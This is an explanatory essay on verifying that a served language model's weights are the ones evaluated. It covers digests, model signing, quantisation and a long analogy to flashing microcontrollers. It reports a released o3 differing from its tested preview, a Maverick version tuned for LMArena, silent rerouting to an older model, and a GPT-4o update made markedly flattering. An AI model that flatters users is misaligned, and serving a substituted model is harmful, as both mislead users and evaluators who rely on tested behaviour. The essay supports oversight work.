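# Checking bit for bit that the served model weights are the weights that were evaluated

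## The claim that the tested model is the served model

A large language model consists of files of numbers, called weights, and a program that computes replies from them. Before a company releases a model, its staff and sometimes outside evaluators test, for example, how often it refuses harmful requests or how much it could help someone break into a computer network. The company publishes the results, and customers, researchers and regulators rely on them. But users get their replies from a separate set of files, on other machines and often in another format, and they cannot confirm from a reply that these files match the ones tested.

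Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that a customer who sends a prompt to a hosted model cannot confirm which model answered, and that an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one now in service. The provider could have passed the customer's request to a cheaper model, or an intruder could have altered the reply on its way out, and the reply would still read well. Judging from the output alone is unreliable even when the replies are good, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

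In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked for a public link between tested and served models at nine companies that offer their own models through an API, the interface other programs use to send prompts. Seven of the nine published numerical safety results, but none published anything that would let an outsider verify that the served files are the ones that produced those results. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 conference paper, found no complete public chain from evaluation to service at any of 13 developers and hosting companies. Both surveys covered only public documentation, so a company may well run such a check internally without disclosing it.

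### Weights, checkpoints and quantised copies

Training adjusts the weights until the program's output is useful. A file stores them in arrays called tensors, each with a name, a shape and a number format. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion weights, which take up some 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Developers save the weights many times during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Serving a model means loading a copy of its weights onto machines that compute replies to users' prompts. The developer may do this itself, or a hosting company may do it with weights that the developer has published or licensed.

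Most models are changed between training and serving. Conversion rewrites the weights in another file format or number format. Some conversions preserve the value of every weight, such as converting 16-bit floating-point numbers to 32-bit ones, which can represent them exactly. But the new file is twice as long and has different bytes. Two files are bit-exact copies only if every bit matches, so files with numerically equal weights may not be bit-exact copies.

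Quantisation goes further and stores each weight with fewer bits, usually as a small whole number with a scale shared by a block of neighbouring weights. Suppose a block holds the weights 0.12, −0.50, 0.33 and 0.05, and the codes may run from −7 to 7, which fits in four bits. The largest magnitude, 0.50, corresponds to 7, so the scale is 0.50 ÷ 7, or about 0.071. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives the codes 2, −7, 5 and 1. The server multiplies these codes by the scale and works with 0.143, −0.500, 0.357 and 0.071, because it can't recover the original weights from the codes and scale. Storing Maverick's weights this way reduces them from 800 gigabytes to about 200, plus the scales.

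Such rounding may or may not change a test result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of a small Llama model. The 4-bit version scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice knowledge test and the 16-bit version 58.9%, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. The rates of toxic replies were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, testers usually evaluate the model at full precision, and the result is carried over to the compressed build, which is rarely rechecked.

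### Checksums, digests and signatures

Comparing 800 gigabytes byte by byte across a network is slow, so engineers compare short values computed from the files. The simplest is a checksum. One kind adds up all the bytes and keeps the last eight bits of the total. Damage to a single byte always changes the result, but raising one byte by five and lowering another by five leaves it the same. Better checksums detect more kinds of accidental damage, but someone can generally alter a file on purpose and keep its checksum with little effort.

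A checker can compare digests to tell whether two weight files are identical. A digest is the output of a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different digest, and finding a second file with the same digest is infeasible. The checker still needs to get the correct digest from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the digest printed beside it.

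A digital signature shows who vouched for a file. The publisher signs the file's digest with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. The signature doesn't show that anyone tested the file, and nothing in the signing process stops a developer from signing the wrong checkpoint.

Digests don't measure how similar two files are, which is a particular problem for models. A careful conversion of the weights and a malicious edit both produce a digest that doesn't match the original, and the mismatch doesn't show which of the two happened.

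### From the final checkpoint to the server

Evaluators need weeks, so they often start on a checkpoint from near the end of training, which the developer then trains further before release. In that case, the weights are expected to differ between test and release. They can also differ by mistake, when someone picks the wrong directory among many with similar names, or because a company deliberately submits a version that it tuned for the test.

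Two cases from April 2025 show how large the difference can be. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs reasoning benchmarks, had tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model. The preview scored 76% on the foundation's first benchmark, and 88% with the limits on computing lifted. The o3 that OpenAI then released scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), and OpenAI confirmed that it was a different model. The preview had also used more computing than the product offers, so the drop does not reflect the change of model alone. In the other case, Meta entered an experimental version of its Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models, and it took second place. The standard version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise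 on standard tests* (2025). LMArena complained that Meta should have made clearer that the first entry was customised for human preference.

After the evaluation, the weights are converted to whatever format the serving software reads. Conversion changes the bytes by design, but it should leave the values unchanged or change them only in a known way. A faulty script can attach a tensor to the wrong name or round values it should copy, and anyone who can edit the script can substitute other weights. Quantisation then deliberately changes nearly every number. The result depends on the tool and its settings, and repeating the step elsewhere does not always produce the same bytes. Hosting companies also make their own quantisation choices. Abraham and Bucknall found OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on two services. Together AI disclosed that it served the model in a 4-bit format, but Groq did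 not disclose its precision. Of the seven hosting companies in their sample, only Together AI published such settings for each model.

Copying the finished file to hundreds or thousands of servers is the only stage at which no byte should change. But downloads can break off, disks can fail, and a server that missed an update may keep running an old file. An insider or intruder can also swap the file deliberately. Comparing digests on each server detects all of these problems, provided the server reports the true digest.

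Developers often update a model without changing its public name. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases over nineteen months under the name deepseek-chat, which the Chinese company DeepSeek offers to programmers. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o markedly more flattering, and the company withdrew it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still held. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) uses the episode to argue that routine maintenance, without any deceit or negligence, is enough to make a test result no longer apply to the system offered under the same name.

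### The argument in four premises

Anyone who applies published test results to a model in service relies, usually without spelling it out, on an argument of this form:

1. The evaluators obtained their results on a fixed, identified artifact, meaning an exact set of files.
2. The served file is that artifact or a specified transformation of it.
3. The serving machines use that file to produce the replies.
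4. What the checker compared determines the behaviour that the evaluators measured.

Therefore the results apply to the served model.

The argument applies the evaluation results to the served model, but it doesn't make those results correct. Ristea and Mavroudis make the same distinction when they split a safety claim into two assertions: that some configuration had a certain property when tested, and that later users reach that configuration. A careless test undermines the first assertion, and comparing files can't fix that. The second assertion may lack support even if the test was sound.

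Premise 1 fails if the evaluation report gives only a product name, since one name can cover many files. Premise 2 fails in the o3 and Maverick cases because the released model was neither the tested one nor a specified transformation of it. The argument includes the words "specified transformation" to allow for quantisation, but they weaken it. Proving that a served file is the correct 4-bit version of the tested model does not prove that the 4-bit version behaves the same way. Premise 4 therefore requires either fresh tests on the quantised file or evidence that the rounding does not change the measured behaviour.

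Premise 3 can fail even when every file is correct. In Anthropic's own apps, safety filters diverted certain prompts meant for Claude Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the company's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had scored. Checking the digests of both models' weights would not have revealed the switch, because both would have matched.

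As for premise 4, hidden instructions, filters and sampling settings shape a reply as well as the weights. *The name is not the model* describes an experiment that sent the same 100 harmful requests to a Gemini model by two routes under one name. Graders judged 57% of the replies harmful on one route and 12% on the other. The experiment could not settle whether the weights differed, though its results pointed more towards a layer of instructions or policy around them. If the weights were identical, a check of the weights alone would have passed both routes. The experiment covered only one model name, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often.

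### Three checkers

How hard the premises are to establish depends on who is checking. A developer checking its own work can read everything, including its checkpoints, conversion scripts and server disks. It mostly worries about errors in its own procedures, such as mixed-up audit results or the accidental deployment of a wrong version, which Schnabl and colleagues say a chain of digests prevents. Developers also worry about insiders and about tampering during deployment, which *AViD Workshop 2026* cites as a reason they are interested in proving which model version is running. Good records and a comparison of digests work well against honest mistakes but do little against an insider who controls the machine that compares the digests.

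A customer of a hosting company sees much less. If the weights are public, the customer can download them and compute the digest, but cannot inspect the company's servers. The suspicion here is mostly commercial. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays for one model and receives a cheaper one, or a distilled one, which is a model trained on another's output. One hosting company, Replicate, labels each deployment with a digest of its content, and Abraham and Bucknall rate this as the strongest link they found. The label helps against silent updates, but it comes from the company under suspicion, which could dishonestly send the old label with new weights.

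An outside evaluator or regulator is in the hardest position. It may have tested a closed model through an API before release and never held the weights. It must account for the developer's incentive to pass. The developer won't hand over valuable weights, and the evaluator won't hand over test questions that the developer could train on. Schnabl and colleagues design their system for this mutual distrust. The evaluator also needs assurance after the test. Ristea and Mavroudis observe that without a way to tell whether the certified model is still in place, auditors must either repeat the audit on a schedule or treat every reply as possibly coming from an uncertified system. Contracts may prevent repeat audits, since six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so.

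Engineers who program small devices solved a simpler version of this problem long ago. They send the code to the device, read its memory back and compare it with the file they built. Comparing this method with model serving helps separate the steps that need only careful bookkeeping from those that depend on trusting the remote machine. The engineer resembles the first of the three checkers, with access to both the file and the device and no reason to suspect tampering with either. The device check was designed more to catch accidents, such as a byte lost on the cable or a faulty memory cell, than to catch a dishonest operator, who could make the device return the expected bytes while it runs different ones.

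## How assembled code is transferred to a device and verified there

A microcontroller is a small single-chip computer, like the one inside a thermostat or a car key. It usually has no screen, keyboard or compiler, so engineers write its program on an ordinary computer (the host) and send the finished bytes to the chip (the target). For such a chip, reading the memory back supports premises 2 and 3 of the argument, that the chip holds the intended program and that it runs the program it holds.

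### From source code to fixed addresses

An assembler translates short written instructions into object code, the numbers that a processor executes. A cross-assembler runs on a host with a different kind of processor from the target's. *Intel Hex Records and Motorola S-Records*, a handout for a course on embedded systems, uses a tiny program for the 8051 microcontroller as an example. The 8051 starts at address 0000 after a reset, so the program has a jump there to the main code at address 0032. The main code idles for one instruction, switches an output pin and jumps back to 0032. The assembler turns this program into eight bytes: 01 32 for the first jump and 00 B2 90 02 00 32 for the main code.

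These numbers are hexadecimal, a system with sixteen digits, 0 to 9 and A to F. Each digit stands for four bits, and two digits stand for a byte. The number 32 means 3 × 16 + 2, or 50, and FF means 255.

The last two bytes of the program, 00 32, are an address. If the main code were anywhere else in memory, its final jump would lead to the wrong place. In a larger program, the assembler or compiler translates each source file separately, before the code's final location is known. A linker then assigns each piece a final address and writes these addresses into the instructions that refer to them. The MS-DOS Encyclopedia's *Intel Hexadecimal Object File Format* contrasts relocatable object files, which keep the information needed to move the code elsewhere, with absolute ones, in which the linker has fixed every address. Engineers load absolute files onto microcontrollers. An absolute file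 describes a memory image, which is a set of addresses and the byte that belongs at each.

### Why the files are text

Intel introduced its hexadecimal format, Intel HEX, in 1973 to load programs from paper tape. Motorola introduced the S-record for its 6800 processor a few years later. Both formats write each byte as two printable characters. Intel (1988) explains in its specification that people can store text on paper tape or punch cards, display it on a terminal, or print it.

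Text could also be sent intact over connections that would have damaged raw bytes. Many serial lines and modems gave certain byte values a special meaning, such as "stop sending", and object code can contain any byte value. A hex file uses only digits, a few letters, the colon and line endings, so it can cross phone lines and serial ports without a special binary protocol, as the course handout notes.

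The receiving device was often an EPROM programmer (called the programmer from here on), a machine that writes data to an EPROM. An EPROM is a memory chip that keeps its contents without power until someone erases it with ultraviolet light. Most EPROM programmers can read Intel HEX, according to Keil's *Intel HEX File Format*. Storing data as text makes the file larger. Debian's *srec_motorola* estimates that data grow about 2.4 times when written as S-records, so the contents of a full 64-kilobyte memory take up roughly 154 kilobytes, which is still manageable.

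### The fields of a record

Both formats divide the image into lines called records. A data record gives a starting address and the bytes to be stored from that address onward. If 02, 33 and 7A belong at addresses 0030, 0031 and 0032, the two formats represent this as follows.

| Field | Intel HEX: `:0300300002337A1E` | S-record: `S106003002337A1A` |
|---|---|---|
| Start mark | `:` | `S` |
| Record type | `00`, data (stands after the address) | `1`, data with a two-byte address (stands after the S) |
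| Length | `03`, the data bytes only | `06`, the address, data and checksum bytes |
| Address | `0030` | `0030` |
| Data | `02337A` | `02337A` |
| Checksum | `1E` | `1A` |

The length field is one byte, so its value can't exceed 255. The handout advises at most 16 or 32 data bytes per line so that as many tools as possible can read the file. This is sensible because ManKier's *srec_examples* reports that some EPROM programmers support only part of the format they are supposed to read.

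To compute the Intel checksum, the sender adds all bytes from the length to the last data byte and keeps the last eight bits of the total:

03 + 00 + 30 + 00 + 02 + 33 + 7A = E2

The checksum is the two's complement of the sum, the number that brings the sum up to 256, or 100 in hexadecimal. Here the sum is E2, so the checksum is 100 − E2 = 1E. The receiver adds up the whole record, including the checksum, and should get 00 after ignoring any overflow beyond eight bits.

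For the S-record, the sender adds the length, address and data:

06 + 00 + 30 + 02 + 33 + 7A = E5

The checksum is the ones' complement of the sum, found by flipping every bit: FF − E5 = 1A. When the receiver includes the checksum in its sum, the result should be FF.

Most lines in a file are data records, but both formats also have a few other record types. In Intel HEX, type 00 holds data and type 01 ends the file, always in the form `:00000001FF`. Types 02 and 04 extend the address. Types 03 and 05 give the address at which the processor should start executing. According to Keil, a device programmer can mostly ignore these two types when writing flash memory. In an S-record file, S1, S2 and S3 records hold data with addresses of two, three and four bytes. Files with these address lengths end with an S9, S8 or S7 record respectively, which can also give the starting address. An S0 record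 is a header, often containing just the letters HDR, and an S5 record gives the number of data records.

Two address bytes reach only 65,536 locations. Motorola lengthened the address field for larger memories. Intel kept the two-byte field and added records that set a base address for all the data records after them. A type 04 record supplies the upper 16 bits of a 32-bit address. In Keil's example, a type 04 record containing FFFF precedes a data record with address 2462, so the data go to FFFF2462. Type 02 records suit the segmented memory of Intel's 8086 processor, and the loading software multiplies their value by 16 before adding it to the data record's address. A value of 1200 gives the base 12000, so a data record with address 2462 goes to 14462.

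The difference between type 02 and type 04 bases matters when a record runs past the end of a 64-kilobyte stretch. Under a type 02 base, Intel's formula wraps the remaining bytes round to the start of the same segment, whereas under a type 04 base they continue into the next stretch. Software that treats the two alike will put some of the record's bytes in the wrong place.

### What the checksums miss

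The checksum is based on a sum, so it doesn't depend on the order of the bytes. Swapping 02 and 33 gives the records `:0300300033027A1E` and `S106003033027A1A`. Both checksums are still correct, although address 0030 now receives 33 instead of 02. The sum also includes the address bytes, so swapping those gives `:0330000002337A1E`, which passes but puts the data at address 3000. Even a record with random contents has about one chance in 256 of passing.

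Each checksum also covers only its own line. The handout's program makes an Intel HEX file of three records:

```
:020000000132CB
:0600320000B29002003252
:00000001FF
```

If the middle line is lost in transfer, the first record and the end record still each add up to 00, so software that relies on the checksums accepts the file. After a reset, the chip jumps to address 0032, where there is no program. The end record lets software detect a transfer that broke off early, but not a record missing from the middle.

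A lost type 04 record can do more damage, because the data records after it remain valid but their bytes go to the wrong region of memory. S-record files don't have this weakness, because each data record contains its full address.

The S-record format also offers a remedy for missing lines, the S5 count record. The handout's S-record file does not use one, but with it the file would look like this:

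```
S10500000132C7
S109003200B2900200324E
S5030002FA
S9030000FC
```

The `0002` in the third line is the number of data records before it. If one of the two is lost, the receiver can detect the mismatch and request the file again. The count doesn't show which line is missing, and it still matches if one line is lost while another arrives twice. The count record can also be lost, and because it is optional, its absence doesn't signal an error. According to Debian's manual page, it is not known whether a file may contain several S5 records or whether the count restarts after each one.

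A cryptographic digest of the whole file would detect the swapped bytes, the lost line, and deliberate edits. But it would only check the file on the host, and the engineer needs to know what is in the chip.

### Programming the chip and reading it back

Software on the host or in the programmer first parses the file by reading each record, checking its length and checksum, and working out the full address of every data byte. It places the bytes in a table that mirrors the chip's memory, called the memory image, which every later step uses. If two records put different bytes at the same address, well-written software rejects the file, because otherwise the image would depend on the order of the records.

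Software can get the addresses wrong even when the file is correct. Microchip's *Intel HEX file Specification* warns that HEX files number every byte, while some Microchip microcontrollers give one address to each pair of bytes. On those chips, the bytes at file addresses 01FC and 01FD share device address 00FE. Some loaders also skip records they don't support. The *MS-DOS Encyclopedia* explains that DEBUG, the MS-DOS debugger, ignored extended-address records without rejecting the file. It therefore loaded data meant for different segments into a single one.

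Next, the programmer connects to the chip and prepares its memory. Renesas' *RL78 Microcontroller (RL78 Protocol A) Serial Programming Guide* (2025) describes the commands for one current family of chips. The programmer can first request the chip's product name and memory layout to check that it is the right part. It then sends an erase command for each block it needs, and can run a blank check to confirm that the erasure worked.

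The programmer has to erase flash memory, the usual kind in microcontrollers, before rewriting it. In a typical flash chip, erasing a block sets all its bits to 1, and writing can only turn a 1 into a 0. If the programmer wrote 7A over an old 33 without erasing first, the location would end up with 32, which has a 1 only where both 7A and 33 have a 1.

The programmer now sends the data and the chip writes them. Renesas' protocol has separate status codes for a damaged transfer, a failed erase and a failed write, so the chip reports many faults immediately. But even if every step returns a success code, the right bytes may not be at the right addresses, because the programmer may have skipped a block or sent bytes that were already in the wrong order.

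The programmer reads the memory and compares it with the image, address by address. This catches any error between the image and the chip that the checksums missed. Swapped bytes fail the comparison at two addresses, and missing records fail at every address they should have filled, unless the memory already holds the same values. The comparison also detects worn memory cells that did not take their new values.

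Comparing a chip with a reference image does not catch errors already in that image. Suppose the host sends a file over a serial connection to a device programmer, which stores it in a buffer, and one line of the file is lost in transit. The programmer writes the incomplete program to the chip, compares the chip with the buffer and reports a match. To catch the fault, the engineer has to compare the chip with the original build output on the host.

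A readback verifies the chip's contents only at the time of reading. If someone later updates the chip, or if the program rewrites parts of its own memory, the earlier match no longer describes what the chip contains.

### One image, many files

The handout's program occupies addresses 0000 to 0001 and 0032 to 0037. No record covers the 48 bytes in between, or anything after 0037. On a chip with 64 kilobytes of memory, the file specifies 8 bytes and leaves the other 65,528 unspecified.

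One way to handle these gaps is to compare only the addresses that appear in the file. This is often good enough after a full erase, because the rest of the memory then normally reads FF. But if the programmer erased only the blocks it was going to write, parts of an older program may remain elsewhere. These do no harm unless a faulty jump leads into them. An intruder could also hide code in the unchecked memory, and the comparison would still succeed.

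A stricter check assigns a fill value, usually FF, to every unused address and then compares the whole memory. SRecord, a set of tools for these formats, includes a filter that fills unused addresses this way, according to ManKier's *Package srecord*. The fill value becomes part of the image, so if one engineer uses 00 and another uses FF for the same program, their images and digests will differ even though both built the program correctly.

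The reverse also happens, and files with different bytes can describe the same image. The example record `:0300300002337A1E` can be split into two shorter ones:

```
:02003000023399
:010032007A53
```

Together they put the same three bytes at the same three addresses. Microchip also notes that records can come in almost any order, because each has its own address, and that its tool accepts comments and lower-case letters. The main limit on reordering is that extended-address records must come before the data they apply to. Some older tools end the file with an empty data record, `:0000000000`, instead of the usual end record. A single SRecord command can also convert the same image from Intel HEX to S-records or back.

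Any of these changes alters the file's digest without changing the program. A matching file digest is good evidence that two engineers have the same image, provided their software interprets the file in the same way, but they can learn very little from a mismatch until they parse both files. Debian's *srec_cmp* describes a tool that parses two files and compares their contents, regardless of the order in which they list the data.

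### Chips that do not release their memory

Manufacturers often have good reason to prevent readback, because a competitor who could read the memory of a purchased product could copy its program. Renesas' protocol for the RL78 has no command for reading out program memory, but it provides two substitutes.

With the verify command, the programmer sends the intended bytes a second time. The chip's firmware compares them with the memory and returns a success code or a verify error. With the checksum command, the chip returns a checksum of the data in an area the programmer specifies.

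The verify command compares every byte, so it finds accidental faults about as well as a readback does. But the comparison happens on the chip, so the engineer has to trust the firmware that returns the status code. If someone had replaced that firmware, it could return the success code whatever the memory contained. Replaced firmware could defeat an ordinary readback too, but to return the right bytes it would have to store the expected image somewhere or be able to reconstruct it, while faking a one-byte success code requires neither.

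A checksum is weaker evidence, because many different contents share the same value. If the chip only adds up the bytes, two swapped bytes go undetected, as they do in a record. A checksum is still useful in a repair shop, where a technician may want to know which version of a program a device contains without having a copy of the image.

On chips where engineers can switch on read protection, they can read the memory back in full at the factory and lock it afterwards. This lets the manufacturer verify the code, but a customer who receives the locked chip can't repeat the check and has to rely on the manufacturer's word.

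### From the source code to the image

A readback compares the chip with the image, but it doesn't show that the image is a correct translation of the source code, which is the part people can read. The Reproducible Builds project (2026) points out that anyone may inspect the source of free software for malicious flaws, but almost all users receive it already compiled. Inspecting the source doesn't reveal a flaw introduced during compilation.

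The project aims to make compilation repeatable to the last bit, so that several people can build the same source independently and compare results. Agreement suggests that nobody tampered with any single build. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, argues for bringing the practice to the main public repository of Python packages and cites the SolarWinds attack as evidence of the danger. Intruders inserted malicious code into that company's network-management software during the build, so a review of the source would not have found it.

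Repeating a build often gives different bytes even when nobody has tampered with it. A compiler may write the date or the name of the working directory into its output. An archive tool may store files in the order the file system lists them, which can vary. A newer version of the compiler may choose different instructions for the same source.

Engineers either remove such differences or record them. To remove them, they make the build use a fixed date, sort the file list and leave out directory names. They record what every build must have in some form, above all the versions of the compiler and libraries. Debian, a free operating system with tens of thousands of software packages, keeps this information in a file called .buildinfo. Someone who wants to repeat a build installs the listed versions and runs the build again.

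In May 2026 Debian began enforcing reproducibility, which had been a goal until then. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that Debian's software now keeps new packages out of the testing branch, which becomes the next release, if a rebuild can't reproduce them. It also blocks new versions of packages that were reproducible before and no longer are. In a follow-up message, Gevers added that the team would consider exceptions for packages whose maintainers could explain why they can't fix the problem. Debian (2026) lists one such exception, granted in November, for a package of Clang compiler libraries.

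Debian's packages go through two tests. A stress test builds a package more than once under deliberately varied conditions to find out whether the result depends on them. The other test tries to reproduce the packages that Debian distributes from their .buildinfo files. *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) calls the second test stricter. Gevers observes that some people consider it the easy one, presumably because the person rebuilding may copy the original environment. Gevers also gives the better reason to care about it, which is that it checks the files people use. A package could pass the stress test and still reach users in a form that nobody can reproduce.

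For forky, the coming Debian release, Reproducible Builds reports that 36,485 packages, or 95.4%, passed the stress test on amd64, the processor type in most PCs. Another 1,256 packages, or 3.3%, produced differing bytes, and 353 did not build. Packages that are the same for every processor type did somewhat better. *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Sibaud, 2026) reports 23,371 successes and 414 failures in May, a success rate of about 98.3%. These figures measure how often a build can be checked. A failure most likely has a harmless cause, such as a stray timestamp, but until someone finds the cause, a rebuild can't rule out tampering.

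### When the compiler is compromised

Suppose an intruder has altered a compiler so that it adds a secret password to every login program it translates. The login program's source code is clean, but its object code contains the password, and so does the memory image that the linker makes from it. When the programmer writes the image to the chip and reads it back, every byte matches, because both the image and the chip's contents contain the password.

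Inspecting the compiler's source may not help either. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in a 1984 lecture how an altered compiler could recognise its own source code and insert the alteration again whenever someone compiled a new version. The malicious code then exists only in the compiler's binary and passes from each version to the next.

Independent rebuilds catch a compromised compiler if at least one of the people rebuilding uses a clean one. This is less likely when they follow a recorded build environment, because they all install the same compiler version. If that version is compromised, they will all produce the same bad bytes, and comparing their builds won't reveal the problem. Cannon notes that the record also helps once a tool is known to be compromised, because people can look up which builds used it, even if nobody has reproduced those builds bit for bit.

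A stronger defence is diverse double-compiling, named by the computer scientist David A. Wheeler. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler should behave like the suspect one, although its bytes will differ because another tool produced them. The checker then uses it to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is a faithful translation of its source, this second result should be identical to what the suspect compiler produces when it compiles that source. The checker should investigate any difference. The method depends on deterministic compilation, and it fails if both compilers contain the same hidden code.

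### What a successful readback depends on

A matching readback is strong evidence under fairly demanding conditions. The build has to be deterministic, or nobody outside the team can tell whether the image came from the published source. The target has to be readable, and the programmer must read the same memory that the processor executes. The engineer also needs a complete copy of the intended image, including the fill value, that did not pass through the same cable or buffer as the data on the chip.

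The device programmer must also be trustworthy, because it both writes the memory and reports on it. If an intruder controlled it, it could load one program and report a match with another. Engineers can guard against this by reading the chip with a second device from a different supplier, which is easy when the chip is on the bench. An ordinary workshop can meet the other conditions too, because one team owns the source code, the host, the programmer and the chip, and has no motive to deceive itself.

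## Identifying the model that was evaluated

Premise 1 requires that the evaluators obtained their results on a fixed set of files, and that someone can later check whether another set of files is the same. An engineer checking a microcontroller compares the bytes at each address, regardless of how the file arranges them. Model files can also arrange the same contents in several ways, so a checker first has to decide what "the same" means.

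### Four grades of sameness

Suppose a model has only three weights, with 1 and 2 in tensor *a* and 0.5 in tensor *b*. In fp16, a common 16-bit number format, their hexadecimal codes are 3C00, 4000 and 3800. Two copies of the model can agree in four ways, listed here from strictest to loosest.

| Grade | What the copies have in common | A copy that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| Same file | Every byte | An exact duplicate |
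| Same tensor bytes | The name, shape, number format and bytes of each tensor | *b* stands before *a*, so the file holds 3800 3C00 4000 |
| Same numerical values | The number that each weight stands for | The weights are in bfloat16, another 16-bit format, as 3F80 4000 3F00 |
| Same outputs | The reply to every input | Different weights whose effects cancel out |

Comparing file digests shows only whether the files are identical, and even harmless edits change a digest. Each file in the widely used safetensors format begins with a header that lists the tensors and can hold notes. A developer who adds a licence note to the header, reorders the tensors or splits one large file into ten gets new digests without changing any weights. To check whether the tensor bytes are unchanged, software has to parse both copies, match the tensors by name and compare their contents, much as tools for HEX files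 compare two memory images.

A checker can compare the numerical values of an fp16 copy and a bfloat16 copy by converting both to 32-bit numbers, which loses nothing. Converting one copy to the other's format could change some weights, because bfloat16 covers a wider range of magnitudes than fp16 but has fewer digits. The three weights in the example fit both formats exactly, but a weight of 1.0009765625 (3C01 in fp16) rounds to 1 in bfloat16. Two weights that are equal as numbers may still have different bits. Zero and minus zero are equal, for instance, but fp16 stores them as 0000 and 8000.

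Models with different weights can still behave identically. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by 2, replaces any negative result with 0, and multiplies by 3. Replacing the 2 and 3 with 4 and 1.5 gives the same results. An input of 5 yields 30 either way, and any negative input yields 0. Testing can't establish that two full-sized models agree on every input, because testers try only some of them. The order of the table also assumes that the same program runs both copies on the same kind of machine, since different software or hardware can change a reply even when the weights are the same.

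The file digest is the sensible minimum for an evaluation record, because it takes one line and anyone who holds the files can check it with standard tools. But it also changes when someone reorders the file or edits its notes, which causes false alarms. A separate digest for each tensor would reduce false alarms, because those edits leave the tensors unchanged. The main signing software does not yet offer tensor digests, and its documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, mentions them only as something future releases could support.

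### How model signing works

A published model is usually a directory that contains weight files, configuration files and a tokenizer, which turns text into numbers. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if the publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine a signed weight file from one release with a signed configuration file from another. The model signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, therefore covers the whole directory with one signature (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025).

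The signing program computes a digest of every file, by default with SHA-256. It writes the file paths and digests into a list called a manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key. It then puts the manifest and the signature into one small file, together with whatever a recipient needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. Signing does not change the model files.

The recipient's program checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the digest of each file on disk and compares it with the listed one. If any digest differs, the check fails. In Red Hat's walkthrough, which uses a small IBM model, Granite 3.2 2B, verification succeeds after the user signs the directory, then fails with a signature mismatch after the user deletes the configuration file. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends verifying straight after download and again just before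 loading the model into memory, because someone could alter the files in between.

The signature covers only the files the manifest lists. By default, the Sigstore library skips files from the version-control system git, and users can exclude others, such as a README. The signer and the verifier have to use the same exclusions. Anyone can edit an excluded file without breaking the signature, so a careless exclusion list could let someone change a file that affects the model's replies, such as the template that formats prompts.

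Signers can use an ordinary key pair, a company certificate, or Sigstore, an open-source project that spares them from guarding a secret key for years. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or GitHub, and receives a certificate tied to that identity and valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signing in a public log, which, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, helps prevent a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. This works only if someone at the company reads the log. In early instructions for its signing tool, Sigstore told signers to watch for unexpected uses of their own identity.

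NVIDIA was the first large distributor to adopt the format. It has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Customers can verify the signatures with NVIDIA's public certificate and open-source tools. OpenSSF has also worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them.

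### The cost of hashing a large model

Computing the digests is the slowest part of both signing and verification, and it takes longer for larger files. In an early benchmark, Sigstore signed a 14-gigabyte model in 12.2 seconds on a machine with 48 virtual processors. When the program split the files into one-gigabyte pieces and hashed them in parallel, signing took 2.1 seconds. On a machine with two virtual processors, signing took about two minutes with either method. These figures come from single runs around 2024. At the same rates, signing the 800 gigabytes of Llama 4 Maverick would take about twelve minutes on the large machine, or two minutes in parallel, and roughly two hours on the small one.

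Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that an ordinary processor can take several minutes to hash 100 gigabytes. They propose hashing the weights on the GPU, the graphics processor that runs the model. Their design arranges the hashes in a tree, so the program has to recompute only part of it after a change.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025) built and measured a system of this kind in *Sentry*. Their largest test model, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights, and hashing it on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds. A GPU was up to 269 times faster with SHA-3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, which many ordinary processors have special instructions to speed up, the same GPU was 1.1 to 30 times faster, depending on the model and the method. These results may not hold for models hundreds of times larger that are spread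 over many GPUs.

Sentry hashes the tensors after they reach GPU memory, so notes in the file header do not affect the digest. It can also produce a separate digest for each layer, which shows where two versions of the model differ. However, a digest computed over a tree differs from the plain SHA-256 digest of the file, so an evaluator who recorded the plain digest could not compare it with Sentry's output. Both sides therefore have to agree on a hashing method beforehand.

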